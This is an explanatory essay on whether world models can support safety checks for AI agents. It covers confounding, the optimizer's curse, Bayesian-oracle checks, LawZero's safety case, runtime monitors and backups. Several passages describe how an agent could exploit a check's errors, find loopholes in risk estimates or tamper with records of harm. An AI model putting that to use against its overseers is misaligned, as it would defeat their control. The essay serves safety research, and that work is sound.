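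In notation introduced by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the 1% is P(harm | delete), the rate of harm among deletions that people chose to make. The 20% is P(harm | do(delete)), the rate when somebody or something deletes folders regardless of the circumstances. Let *u* be the hidden cause, here whether anybody needs the folder. Then

P(harm | delete) = Σ P(harm | delete, *u*) P(*u* | delete) = 6/606 ≈ 1%

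P(harm | do(delete)) = Σ P(harm | delete, *u*) P(*u*) = 200/1,000 = 20%

The two lines differ only in the share of folders that are needed. A million more deletions by careful staff would only make the 1% estimate more precise. Recording what the staff found out by asking would help more.

A hidden cause can also make a safe action look dangerous. Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, point out that drivers brake hard when they are in danger, so a model trained on driving records can learn that braking makes a collision more likely. They correct this by penalising the model during training whenever it predicts that braking harder in the same manoeuvre increases the risk. This works because engineers know in advance which way braking should affect risk, but nobody could write such a rule for most actions on a company's computers.

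*How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives the condition under which the two probabilities agree: the recorded action must carry no information about the world beyond what the recorded history contains. The staff's deletions do not meet this condition, because their deleting a folder is evidence that nobody needed it.

The same paper distinguishes both probabilities from the question of what would have happened in one particular past episode if the action had been different. Answering that question requires information about what happened later. Suppose a company blocks the deletion of some logs in February. If an auditor asks for those logs the following January, the company learns that deleting them would have done harm. Driving world models usually receive only the start of an episode, so they lack this later information. When a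 simulator replayed the same traffic with a different action, the predictions of two such models did not match what happened.

### Manoeuvres that human drivers avoid

World models for driving learn mostly from recordings of human drivers. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer et al., 2026) argues that such a model is reliable only for combinations of situation and action that those drivers produced. Using it to judge an AI driver is off-policy evaluation, which means using data gathered under one way of choosing actions to estimate how another would turn out.

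A standard method for off-policy evaluation gives each recorded case a weight:

estimated harm = (1/*N*) Σ harmᵢ × π(*a*ᵢ | *s*ᵢ) / β(*a*ᵢ | *s*ᵢ)

Here β is the probability that a human driver takes action *a*ᵢ in situation *s*ᵢ, and π is the probability that the AI driver does. Suppose humans pull out into a very short gap in traffic once in 10,000 opportunities, and the AI would do so half the time. Each recorded case then gets a weight of 5,000, so the estimate depends on a few drives. If humans never pull out into such a gap, the records contain no direct evidence about the manoeuvre. A world model will still produce a prediction by extrapolating from other manoeuvres, and that prediction may look as convincing as any other.

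Oefinger and colleagues tested whether two driving models, Vista and Epona, follow instructions. Each model generated 400 videos of a car instructed to perform one of eight manoeuvres, and another program identified what the car did. The car's manoeuvre matched the instruction in 33% of Vista's videos and 54% of Epona's, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. Both models were poor at starting and stopping. On average, the car stayed within half a lane's width of the intended path for 1.6 seconds in Vista and 3.2 seconds in Epona. Vista did worse although its videos scored better for visual realism. The test did not examine whether other road users reacted realistically, which would probably be harder.

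Human drivers also get out of most dangerous situations in time, so recordings of danger usually end safely. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested Vista and another model, GEM, on dashcam footage from just before real crashes, and the models often generated a future without a collision. A world model trained on the work of competent system administrators might be too optimistic for the same reason.

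### Choosing the action that looks safest

Another error appears when an agent uses the predictions to choose among actions. Suppose it compares 100 actions, each with a true 10% risk of harm. The world model's risk estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 in natural log-odds. The agent picks the action with the lowest predicted risk. Since the actions are equally risky, this is the one whose risk the model underestimates most.

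The average underestimate is σ × *m*_N, where σ is the standard deviation of the errors and *m*_N is the expected maximum of *N* independent draws from a standard normal distribution. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) explains this for the equivalent case of picking the highest estimate.

| Actions compared | Average underestimate (standard deviations) | Typical predicted risk of the chosen action | True risk |
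|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.3% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.9% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.4% | 10% |

A check that used this model to allow only actions with a predicted risk below 1% would pass fewer than one in 100 of these actions picked at random. But if somebody picked the action with the lowest predicted risk out of 100, the check would pass it more than half the time.

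Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who choose the option with the best estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if the estimates are unbiased. The reasoning does not require normal errors or equally harmful options. Let *h*(*a*) be an action's true harm and *e*(*a*) the amount by which the model underestimates it. If *â* has the lowest predicted harm and *a** has the lowest true harm, then

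*h*(*â*) − *e*(*â*) ≤ *h*(*a**) − *e*(*a**)

*e*(*â*) ≥ *e*(*a**) + [ *h*(*â*) − *h*(*a**) ]

If the model is right on average about every fixed action, *e*(*a**) averages zero. The term in brackets is never negative. On average, the model therefore underestimates the harm of the chosen action by at least as much as that action's harm exceeds the best action's. Qu and colleagues prove the same result for driving plans.

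The effect is weaker when some options really are much better than others. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) give figures for three options whose estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1. If the options are equally good, the expected disappointment is 0.85. If their true values are one standard deviation apart, it is 0.54, and the chance of picking the best option is 73%. If they are three standard deviations apart, the expected disappointment is 0.07 and the chance of picking the best option is 98%.

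Correlated errors also weaken the effect, because an error shared equally by every option does not change the choice. If the errors for every pair of the 100 actions have a correlation of 0.75, the average underestimate falls by half, to about 1.25 standard deviations.

Selection matters even when there is only one proposal, because a check allows only what it rates as safe. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) has a calculation that applies here. Suppose an action's true risk is one standard deviation above the limit. The check allows it about 16% of the time, and when it does, it underestimates the risk by 1.53 standard deviations on average.

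A world model could score much better on randomly chosen actions than on the actions an agent selects with its help. Weather forecasting involves no such selection, so ECMWF's scores measure accuracy on the weather its users actually get.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where AI systems learn from rewards, call this problem model exploitation. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured it on simulated robot tasks. A planner tried thousands of action sequences in a world model and looked for the one whose predicted result was closest to an image of the goal. On the Metaworld set of tasks, its top-rated plan failed in 68 of 112 cases. In all 68, the real result was further from the goal than the predicted one, typically 2.3 times as far.

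The planner's measure of distance from the goal worked well on real results, ranking a random success above a random failure 94% of the time. On predicted results, it did so 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Searching four times as many plans improved the predicted result in 108 of the 112 tasks, but the number solved fell from 45 to 43. With another world model, the number solved rose from 27 to 34, which could be due to chance.

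The larger search did help on PushT, where the robot pushes a T-shaped block into place, raising successes from 62 to 70 out of 96. The world model was accurate enough there to identify good plans, and most failures occurred because the planner had not tried one. When Jia and colleagues lowered the numerical precision of the PushT models far enough, most failures came from plans the model overrated, as on Metaworld. Whether more searching helps or harms therefore depends on how large the model's errors are compared with the real differences between plans.

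### Disturbing a learned atmosphere

Meteorologists can put a hurricane into a learned weather model and compare the result with known physics, although they cannot run the same experiment on the real Atlantic. *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* (Hakim and Masanam, 2023) reports tests of this kind on Pangu-Weather. The researchers replaced the changing weather with a steady seasonal average, which is smoother than any state in the training data, and added disturbances in one place. The effects spread outwards at realistic speeds. The researchers had expected them to appear all over the world at once, because nothing in the training had ruled that out.

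In one experiment, Hakim and Masanam created an area of low pressure several kilometres up and left the surrounding winds unchanged. Air began to flow towards the centre, then gradually turned. After six hours it was moving almost parallel to the lines of equal pressure, as expected from the Earth's rotation. In another experiment, areas of low pressure over the subtropical Atlantic grew into hurricanes only if they started more than about 5 hPa below normal. A strong one died out when the researchers removed all the water vapour. These comparisons were qualitative, and the researchers did not run the same experiments in a physics-based model.

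In a later test, *Assimilating Observed Surface Pressure into ML Weather Prediction Models* (2024) compared how a physics-based model and two learned models, SFNO and GraphCast, responded to a local disturbance. The physics-based model produced a gravity wave, a ripple in the air that travels outwards. SFNO produced a weak one and GraphCast produced none. Both learned models also responded much too strongly near the disturbance.

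In *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS*, ECMWF researchers tried more extreme changes. They removed all sea ice from the starting state of an experimental AIFS and slightly warmed the water where it had been. The ice returned gradually, starting in the winter hemisphere, and its area recovered faster than its volume, as expected from physics. In a test of ocean swell, a version with no sea ice variables carried the waves across the oceans realistically but put the Antarctic ice edge too far north.

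The closest equivalent in meteorology to an agent's search is calculating which small disturbance to the starting state will alter a forecast most. *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (2026) used the learned model FuXi to find such disturbances for tropical cyclones, and they developed in much the same way in WRF, a physics-based model. In this case, at least, the search found real sensitivities of the atmosphere and not just errors in the learned model.

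These results are encouraging, but the atmosphere makes the task easier. AIFS receives most of what determines the weather over the next six hours. When a model's inputs include every important cause, no hidden cause can make the two probabilities differ, so an area of low pressure should develop in the same way whether a passing storm or a researcher put it there. In the log folder example, by contrast, the important cause is missing from the data. Weather records also contain many natural disturbances to learn from, whereas the early training data for the climate model ACE2 lacked such variety in carbon dioxide.

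### Reducing the errors

The most direct remedy is to vary the training actions deliberately. If a company randomly chose which folders to delete in a test copy of the server, nobody's private knowledge could influence the choice, and P(harm | delete) would equal P(harm | do(delete)). But the copy must include whoever needs the folders, and random deletions on the live server would cause the harm the check is meant to prevent.

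Qu and colleagues avoid this problem in driving by staging mistakes in a simulator. Half-trained AI drivers, random disturbances and scripted errors such as late braking produce the failures, and an expert AI driver labels what the car should have done. The complete system finished an average of 95% of each route in the CARLA simulator, more than any system they compared it with. *ReSim* (2025) also adds simulated bad driving to human recordings. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* uses real accident videos instead, including 6,194 crash clips. The resulting model was better at predicting imminent collisions and rarely predicted false ones. However, accidents do not happen at random, so a model trained on videos of them can still learn the wrong causes.

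Randomised training data do not remove the effect of selection either. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which the data come from random treatments and the model is accurate on average, but the treatment with the best predicted outcome achieves nothing. The model fits badly in one part of the range, and its best prediction falls in that part.

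A developer can also train several models and treat disagreement among them as a warning, which Oefinger and colleagues call a heuristic. It works for errors that differ from model to model. Averaging five models with independent errors would cut the underestimate for the safest-looking of 100 actions from 2.5 to about 1.1 of the original standard deviations. But five models trained on the careful staff's deletions would all predict a 1% risk of harm, so their agreement would be falsely reassuring.

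Another option is to add a penalty for unfamiliar actions:

score(*a*) = predicted harm(*a*) + λ*u*(*a*)

Here *u*(*a*) measures how unlike the training data an action is, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If the penalty is always at least as large as the model's underestimate, an action's true harm can never exceed its score, however many actions the agent compares. It is hard to know whether the penalty is large enough, because developers have the least evidence about errors on unfamiliar actions. Qu and colleagues add that keeping a planner close to its data gives up any improvement that lies outside those data. Oefinger and colleagues include in their ladder of requirements a step where a world model refuses to judge actions outside its declared operating range, but they note that reliable methods for detecting such cases do not yet exist.

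Smith and Winkler propose moving each estimate towards what is typical for options of that kind, by an amount that depends on how noisy the estimates are. For the 100 equally harmful actions, all the differences between estimates are noise, so the correct adjustment would return every estimate to 10%. Making this adjustment requires a good idea of the typical risk and the size of the errors. The same uncertainty affects cautious Bayesian bounds on the probability of harm.

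Cutting the number of options an agent compares from 1,000 to 10 only halves the average underestimate, from 3.2 to 1.5 standard deviations. Staying close to actions that have worked before can be more effective. On 168 new Metaworld tasks, Jia and colleagues averaged the 30 recorded demonstrations that best matched each task and used the result without consulting the world model. This solved 127 tasks, compared with at most 87 when the world model chose among the same 30. However, the method required the target position of the robot's hand, and much of its advantage came from placing the hand correctly.

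Keeping the check's predictions out of the agent's planning should also help. The underestimate of 2.5 standard deviations arises because the agent chooses using predictions that contain the same errors as the check's. If the agent ranked its options using unrelated estimates, the check's error on the chosen action would be no larger than usual. The separation would be incomplete if the agent and the check relied on similar language models.

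### What a capable agent must know about causes

An agent that copes well with change may already have the causal knowledge needed for a check. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that any agent able to keep solving a decision task across a sufficiently large set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of the process that generates its data, however its developers trained it. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that AI systems capable of carrying out dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible, and the theorem gives this argument some support. It also implies that a check without a causal model must fail under some of these changes, even if its record so far is perfect.

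*General agents contain world models* (2025) suggests recovering world models from agents and using them to find faults in the agents' behaviour. It also proves that an agent pursuing only immediate results can act optimally without learning how its actions change the environment, a limit that matters for delayed harm. Such an agent could be excellent at freeing disk space today and contain no knowledge of what happens at the audit in January.

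## Can caution make up for an inaccurate world model?

Supporters of Guaranteed Safe AI argue that an action check can work with an imprecise model, as long as the model never makes a harmful action look safe. If the model makes a safe action look harmful, the check blocks something useful but usually does no damage.

### Predicting a range instead of a value

One way to build such a model is over-approximation. Let *R*(*s*, *a*) be the set of states that could really follow action *a* in situation *s*, and let *M*(*s*, *a*) be the set that the model allows. The model over-approximates reality if, for every relevant situation and action,

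*R*(*s*, *a*) ⊆ *M*(*s*, *a*)

If *M* contains no harmful state, neither does *R*, so the check can safely allow the action. If *M* does contain one, a strict check blocks the action, whether the danger is real or comes only from the model's vagueness.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, gives the example in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50. The prediction is correct whether the temperature is 12 or 49. It is all an operator needs to know if a machine overheats at 60, but it isn't useful if the machine overheats at 45. Ammann concludes that, for safety, a model must be accurate but need not be exact.

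The same idea works for probabilities. An ordinary probabilistic model gives one number for each risk. With imprecise probability, a modeller keeps a whole set *K* of probability distributions and uses the highest risk in the set:

upper probability of harm = max over *P* in *K* of *P*(harm)

Suppose an agent proposes to pay a supplier two days before the deadline. According to bank records, 1% of such payments arrive late. Nobody knows what the supplier would do about a late payment, but it has no reason to end the contract over a punctual one. The probability of losing the contract is therefore between 0 and 1%, and the check can use 1% without predicting how the supplier would react. If the agent proposes to pay late, the range is 0 to 100%, so the check has to block the payment.

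Dalrymple and colleagues recommend treating human behaviour this way because it may be impossible to build a model of people that is both accurate and understandable. The world model would list the actions each person might take, and the verifier would have to show that the plan is safe whichever of these actions people take.

Over-approximation solves two of the problems in judging unfamiliar actions. In the earlier example, somebody still needed 200 of a company's 1,000 old log folders, and the records did not show which. A model that assumes somebody might need any of the folders cannot be misled by the gap in the records. An agent that searches for the safest-looking action cannot exploit the model either, because a true upper limit on harm holds for every action, including the one the agent picks. But the check would block all 1,000 deletions, 800 of which are harmless. To allow some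 of them, the company needs a fact that rules out harm, such as that it has retired the only program that could ever open a certain folder.

The difficulty is therefore in making *M* complete rather than precise. The model's builder must be sure that *M* leaves out nothing that could happen, which is very hard to establish in an open environment.

### A committee of theories

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a form of caution based on probabilities. They consider a set of theories about the world, one of which is correct. Averaging the theories' forecasts is dangerous if the correct theory is outweighed by the others. Using the most pessimistic forecast is safe, but it means any far-fetched theory can block an action. They propose using the most pessimistic forecast from the theories that are still reasonably plausible.

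Plausibility here means posterior probability, which combines a theory's prior probability (before the data) with how well it predicted the data:

*P*(theory | data) ∝ *P*(theory) × *P*(data | theory)

The check ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. The estimated risk is the highest probability of harm under any theory it keeps.

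Suppose an agent proposes to delete some server logs, and the check considers three theories.

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Posterior as a share of the running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the logs | 0.90 | 0.001 | 100% |
| A program sometimes reads them | 0.09 | 0.02 | 9.1% |
| An auditor will probably ask for them | 0.01 | 0.6 | 1% |

The average risk, weighted by the posteriors, is

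0.90 × 0.001 + 0.09 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.0087

With α set to 5%, the check drops the auditor theory and estimates the risk at 2%. With α set to 1%, it keeps all three theories and estimates the risk at 60%. If the company accepts an estimated risk of up to 5%, the first setting allows the deletion and the second blocks it, even though the theories and evidence are the same.

The paper proves a result that can guide the choice of α. If

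α < δ × *P*(true theory)

where *P* is the prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimated risk is never lower than the true risk, for any action at any time. The reason is that the true theory produced the data, so the data rarely count heavily against it. If the true theory starts with a prior of one third, there is at most a 3% chance that its posterior will ever fall to 1%. With equal priors for the three theories, the guarantee therefore holds with a probability of at least 97% when α is 1%, and at least 85% when α is 5%.

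A realistic check would have to include far more than three theories. If the true theory had a prior of one in a million, 95% confidence would require α to be below one in 20 million, and the check could then reject an action because of a very implausible theory.

The most important assumption is that the true theory is among those considered. If nobody had thought of the auditor theory, the other two would have posteriors of about 0.91 and 0.09, and even the most cautious check would give a risk of no more than 2%. If the auditor theory were true, that estimate would be thirty times too low, and no setting of α would correct it. Bengio and colleagues note that their first convergence result can be adapted to this situation, so that belief settles on the theories closest to the true one. But the closest theory is the one that best predicts the data as a whole, and it could still be badly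 wrong about a rare harm.

Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. Each lever's average reward depended on a hidden pattern of ten zeros and ones, so there were 1,024 possible theories of the machine. If a single reward exceeded a threshold, the machine exploded and the game ended, so the most profitable levers were also the most dangerous. The researchers gave the check all 1,024 theories, including the true one.

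In 10,000 games at each setting, a very small α made the check reject almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, the check rarely rejected anything and the agent often died. At values in between, the check did about as well as one that used the average risk, sometimes better and sometimes worse. Even with a check that knew the true theory and limited the risk of each action to 10%, the agent died often, because 25 actions with a 10% risk each carry a 93% chance of an explosion.

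Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem because more data may not eliminate it. Some simple theories that treat harmless actions as harmful may fit any amount of data. For example, the theory that deleting logs is harmless until 2030 and disastrous afterwards fits every record made so far. They also ask how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in the risk estimate when a neural network only approximates the posteriors.

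Keeping several theories can also help prevent tampering with records of harm. In the paper's example, one theory predicts harm and another predicts only whether somebody records harm. No data can distinguish them as long as the recording works. A check that keeps both can block an action that would tamper with the records, provided that the first theory counts tampering as harm.

### What LawZero's safety case claims

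The 2026 safety case for Scientist AI relies less on the most pessimistic theory and more on a predictor that reports its uncertainty honestly. Bengio and colleagues want to train the predictor to approximate the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach from the available data. The training data would mark people's statements as claims rather than facts, so if a vendor writes that an update is safe, the predictor would learn that the vendor wrote this and would have to estimate separately whether it is true. Training would also never reward the predictor for what happens after people use its answers, which is meant to give it no incentive to influence events.

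The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

*P*(dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

The paper groups randomly initialised predictors by their overall distance from the ideal reasoner. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. The paper argues that *R* is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In its example, a predictor supervises a mental-health chatbot, and the harm occurs only if it wrongly approves 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

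Bengio and colleagues call that figure illustrative, and the theorem does not assume independence. But they argue, rather than prove, that *R* and *C* are small, and they say that neither can be directly computed in practice. Experiments could show that a proposed value of *R* is too low, but not that it is right.

The argument also covers only harms that require many coordinated errors or very large errors. A single ordinary mistake can delete the wrong folder, and the safety case leaves out honest mistakes.

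In its announcement, LawZero says that accuracy and safety reinforce each other. Accuracy here means closeness to the ideal reasoner's answers, which can themselves be wrong if the data are poor. The paper argues that as computing power grows, the predictor will approach those answers, and it will become rare for the predictor to be confident when the ideal reasoner is not. Both claims depend on assumptions about training, and neither comes with a figure for how much computing power is enough. Ammann explains that a proof of this kind is weaker than a proven upper bound, because it doesn't let people rely on the estimate they have at any given moment.

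The safety case also requires a correct theory to be among those the system can express. Bengio and colleagues defend this by pointing out that ordinary language, mathematics and computer code can express every known scientific theory. That makes it more plausible that the true theory has a nonzero prior probability, but that probability could be tiny, since they favour priors that shrink exponentially as a theory's description gets longer. A theory that takes 40 bits to describe might start at about one in a trillion, and α in the committee method would have to be smaller than that.

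The check can also miss risks that accumulate. Suppose it allows any action that raises the log-odds of a disaster by less than 0.05, which multiplies the odds by up to about 1.05. If 100 increases close to that limit add up, they multiply the odds by about 148, and a risk of 1 in 10,000 becomes about 1.5%. The safety case must therefore assume that the total risk would stay within its limit if the predictor matched the ideal reasoner. It leaves methods for dividing a total risk limit among many actions to future work.

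### Short horizons and a backup

Engineers who cannot verify a complicated controller often add a simpler one as a backup. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes this design, called the simplex architecture. The primary controller operates the system under normal conditions. A monitor detects when the system is approaching a safety limit and, if necessary, switches control to the backup. In Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from flying into the ground, the backup is a preset manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

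In the original design, engineers prove in advance that the backup is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation, so the backup can also be something hard to verify, such as a neural network. In one case study, the design provably prevented collisions within groups of F-16 aircraft, even though the neural networks flying them sometimes gave unsafe commands.

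Ammann suggests a similar arrangement for AI. Before each step, the check predicts whether the backup could still bring the system to safety afterwards. If so, the AI continues. If not, the backup takes over while recovery is still possible. The world model then has to be right only about the next few steps, perhaps as few as two, and not about everything the AI will ever do.

If a model has a one in a thousand chance of error at each step, the bound from Dalrymple and colleagues gives it at least a 99.8% chance of being right for two steps. Some errors are still likely over a long run of steps, so a short horizon helps only if the system detects each error and recovers before the error does harm.

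A runtime monitor detects errors by comparing what happens with what the model predicted. If the model predicts that a deletion will free 30 to 45 gigabytes and it frees only 12, the monitor can stop the agent and alert an administrator. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, where they also want monitors to check whether the car is still within its declared operating range. If it is not, a backup system would take over, and it would have to meet only a core set of safety requirements, under weaker assumptions about the surroundings.

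A monitor cannot detect an error that has no visible effect yet. For example, if an auditor will need the logs next January, every observation may match the predictions until then. Over-approximation makes this worse, because the wider the predicted range, the fewer observations fall outside it. If the model had predicted between 0 and 100 gigabytes, the monitor would not have raised the alarm at 12.

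The backup also needs an action that can prevent or undo the harm. Instead of deleting folders, the agent could move them into storage for two years so that the backup could restore them. But no backup can retrieve a confidential file that an agent has sent to a competitor. Stopping isn't always safe either, since an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave neither copy usable.

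### The argument over Guaranteed Safe AI

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that proofs about a world model apply only to a simplified picture of the world. Dickson gives the example of NASA's Perseverance lander, whose engineers had a guarantee that its onboard software would run as designed, but no proof that the craft would land safely on Mars or that a faulty transistor would not disable its computer. Dickson would accept using formal models to roughly estimate failure rates, but objects to claims that AI systems can be proven never to fail in the physical world.

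Ammann replies that this is a false choice, because a proof can establish a limit other than zero, such as at most a 1% chance that part of a machine will exceed 15 °C. Dickson also objects that a proof about the world needs detailed data on starting conditions. Ammann answers that precise predictions need such data but that a limit often does not. She adds that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Her replies show that imprecise guarantees are coherent and can be useful, but they don't explain how anyone would establish a limit such as the 1%.

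Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing tool, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024) that a world model only moves the problem, because its makers then have to show that it matches reality, parts of which nobody understands. Hatfield-Dodds would rather have researchers list the specific threats and examine those directly. In a later comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds dismissed the idea that useful over-approximations are feasible, called the agenda "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration project.

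Another critic asked how anyone could over-approximate human psychology to prove that an AI will not manipulate people. One suggestion was to assume that no message shorter than *N* bits can manipulate a person. The AI would then output one bit per use, such as a yes or a no, and people would stop after *N* uses. This limit might be sound if someone could justify a value for *N*, but an AI restricted in this way could not write an email to a customer.

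Ammann's most detailed example of a useful over-approximation is a test for viruses. It would compare every protein of a virus with every protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus into a cell, the virus could not infect anyone, and nobody would need to simulate a human body. Ammann accepts that the test would also reject some helpful gene therapies, and that nobody can yet build a full defence on it. The test depends on biologists knowing every route into a cell. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that they know nearly enough, and said that a related proposal, to verify that synthetic DNA is safe, would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

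Even software can operate in an environment too open for a proof. A commenter on Dickson's essay points out that programmers can prove that a program resists attack, because the requirement concerns their own program, but proving that it will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server through a series of innocent requests is much harder. That proof would need a model of every system the program might contact. Similarly, a proof about the server agent would need a model of the auditor.

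Ammann and her critics disagree less about open environments than their tone suggests. She says Guaranteed Safe AI suits subjects that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains. She doesn't think it is promising for making chatbots safe, because natural language is too open, or for problems that depend on what particular people do. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite well-understood domains when they discuss whether the approach is feasible, but much more general AI when they discuss why it matters.

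Hatfield-Dodds also thinks runtime monitoring is an excellent idea, but that a real guarantee would make it pointless. The second claim is too strong, because the guarantee depends on the model, and a monitor can test whether the model still holds.

### How much caution is worth paying for

A cautious check has to justify the useful actions it blocks. One way to set the balance is to compare the cost of the harm with the cost of a needless block. If the harm is *L* times as costly, blocking is worthwhile when

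estimated risk × *L* > 1

For the deletion with three theories, this gives different answers depending on how the check estimates the risk.

| Estimate | Risk | Block if the harm is at least this many times as costly as a block |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the three theories | 0.87% | 115 |
| Worst case without the auditor theory | 2% | 50 |
| Worst case with the auditor theory | 60% | 1.7 |

All three estimates lead to a block if losing the logs would be 1,000 times as bad as keeping them unnecessarily, and none does if the two would be equally bad. The choice between the average and the worst case matters when the stakes are in between. A fixed 5% limit for every action is therefore hard to defend, because it is far too lenient for a catastrophe and may be too strict for a small inconvenience.

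A very cautious check may also be safe in theory but too obstructive to use, like the web model that blocked almost every action it should have asked about. A check that refers 1% of a million daily actions to people gives them 10,000 cases a day to review, and they will probably begin to approve them without much thought. Managers may then raise α until the complaints stop, which weakens the guarantee.

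Often, a less wasteful response is to find out more. Suppose the agent asks the accounts department whether any audit needs the logs. Assume the department says no 95% of the time when no audit needs them, and 5% of the time when one does. After a no, the auditor theory's posterior probability falls from 1% to about 0.05%. Even with α at 1%, the check now drops that theory, estimates the risk at 2% and allows the deletion. But the agent will ask only if a person or the system itself has proposed that theory.

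## Can the environment be narrowed until trust is earned?

Even a very cautious check fails if nobody has thought of the relevant danger. Another option is to let an agent act, and to trust its world model, only where people can list most of the dangers. Makers of self-driving cars do something similar when they state an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds and weather the car is designed for. The car should stop or hand over control when it leaves those conditions.

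A declared operating range would do the same for a world model. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) asks developers to state, for every strong safety claim, the operating domain, the assumptions, how far ahead the claim holds, any adversary it allows for and the remaining ways the model could fail. For the server agent, a company might declare that its model predicts, up to a week ahead, the effects of deleting files that the agent created in the past day. This range excludes the logs that the auditor needs, because the agent did not create them.

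A range can include rules as well as physical conditions. *Position* (2026), a paper about AI agents built on language models, gives the example of a robot that can cross a crowded hospital corridor but, under hospital policy, may not enter it at certain hours. If the robot enters anyway, every guarantee that depended on the range no longer holds.

### Five levels of evidence

Developers who test an AI driver inside a world model need to know whether the results count as evidence. Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels for judging this, and a model must satisfy each level before it can qualify for the next. They adapted the levels from the procedures engineers use to accredit conventional simulators. Those procedures compare a simulator with physics or recorded data, but when a world model generates a new future, there is no recording of that future to compare it with.

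| Level | Claim | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Generation quality | The simulated world looks realistic | Scores for image and motion quality |
| 1. Action-robust | Different actions have correspondingly different results | Tests of whether the simulated car follows commands |
| 2. Envelope-declared | Predictions are valid within a stated range and time limit | Comparison with real behaviour inside the range, and a detector that refuses cases outside it |
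| 3. Failure-attributable | Developers can tell whether the world model or the AI driver caused a failure | Known signs of failure outside the range, checked against records of real failures |
| 4. Verdict-transfer-validated | Within the range, success in simulation predicts success in reality | A measured correlation between simulated and real results |

Suppose a simulated car hits a cyclist at a junction. A model at level 1 would have shown something different if the car had braked. At level 2, the developers also know that the junction and the weather are within the range of conditions where the model has matched reality. At level 3, they can tell whether the AI driver hit the cyclist through its own error or the world model made the cyclist appear from nowhere. At level 4, they have evidence that AI drivers with fewer such collisions in simulation also have fewer on real roads.

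Engineers choose a conventional system's range when they design it, but a learned world model's range depends on its training data, including the actions it covers. Developers therefore have to discover the model's limits. For example, the data might contain many wet roads and many roundabouts but hardly any wet roundabouts. Developers also lack reliable detectors for such cases, which makes level 2 hard to reach.

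Oefinger and colleagues call the levels an initial proposal. They have not yet shown that the five together are sufficient or that the order is right, and they have tried only the lower ones.

### Better pictures and worse steering

Those trials were the tests of Vista and Epona, in which Vista had the more realistic videos but followed commands less well.

| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
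| Fréchet video distance (lower is more realistic) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| The same, using features more sensitive to faults in motion | 51.6 | 86.1 |
| Average distance from the intended path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Finished within 3 m of the intended endpoint | 8% | 28% |

The Fréchet video distance compares statistical features of generated and real videos. It does not measure whether a video follows the commands, so a convincing video of a left turn scores well even if the command was to turn right. A program estimated the car's path from each video. Its average error on real videos was 0.77 m, much smaller than the 2.2 m gap between the models.

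Neither model reached level 2. Oefinger and colleagues measured how long each simulated car stayed near its commanded path, but they did not compare the car's behaviour with real driving or test a detector. The two models also differ in design, training data and size, so this single pair shows only that the rankings can reverse.

A larger study of robots found that realism and accuracy often go together. For *GigaWorld-1*, people scored long simulated episodes from more than 100 teams' competition entries, mainly on whether each episode succeeded or failed as the real one had. Measures of visual fidelity correlated with these scores at 0.78 on average. Part of that correlation comes from the scoring itself, because an episode with the right outcome scored 3 if it looked good and 2 if it did not. Background steadiness, which a model can maximize by ignoring every action and showing a still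 picture, had a correlation of −0.45.

*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the result closest to level 4. It covers six robot control programs, with 90 real sessions for each. A world model, HF-WM, received the first image of each session and the robot's actions, and predicted the rest as video. GPT-5 then judged whether the robot had succeeded. Across the six programs, the predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.983. With so few programs, a standard calculation gives a 95% interval of about 0.85 to 0.998, and even the low end is a strong correlation.

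HF-WM's training may have helped. Most robot recordings show successes, so Tu and colleagues altered the recorded actions, for example by mistiming the grip, and rewarded the model for videos that followed the altered actions and looked physically plausible. The test, however, used actions fixed in advance. If a control program reacted to the predicted images, the predictions could drift further from reality.

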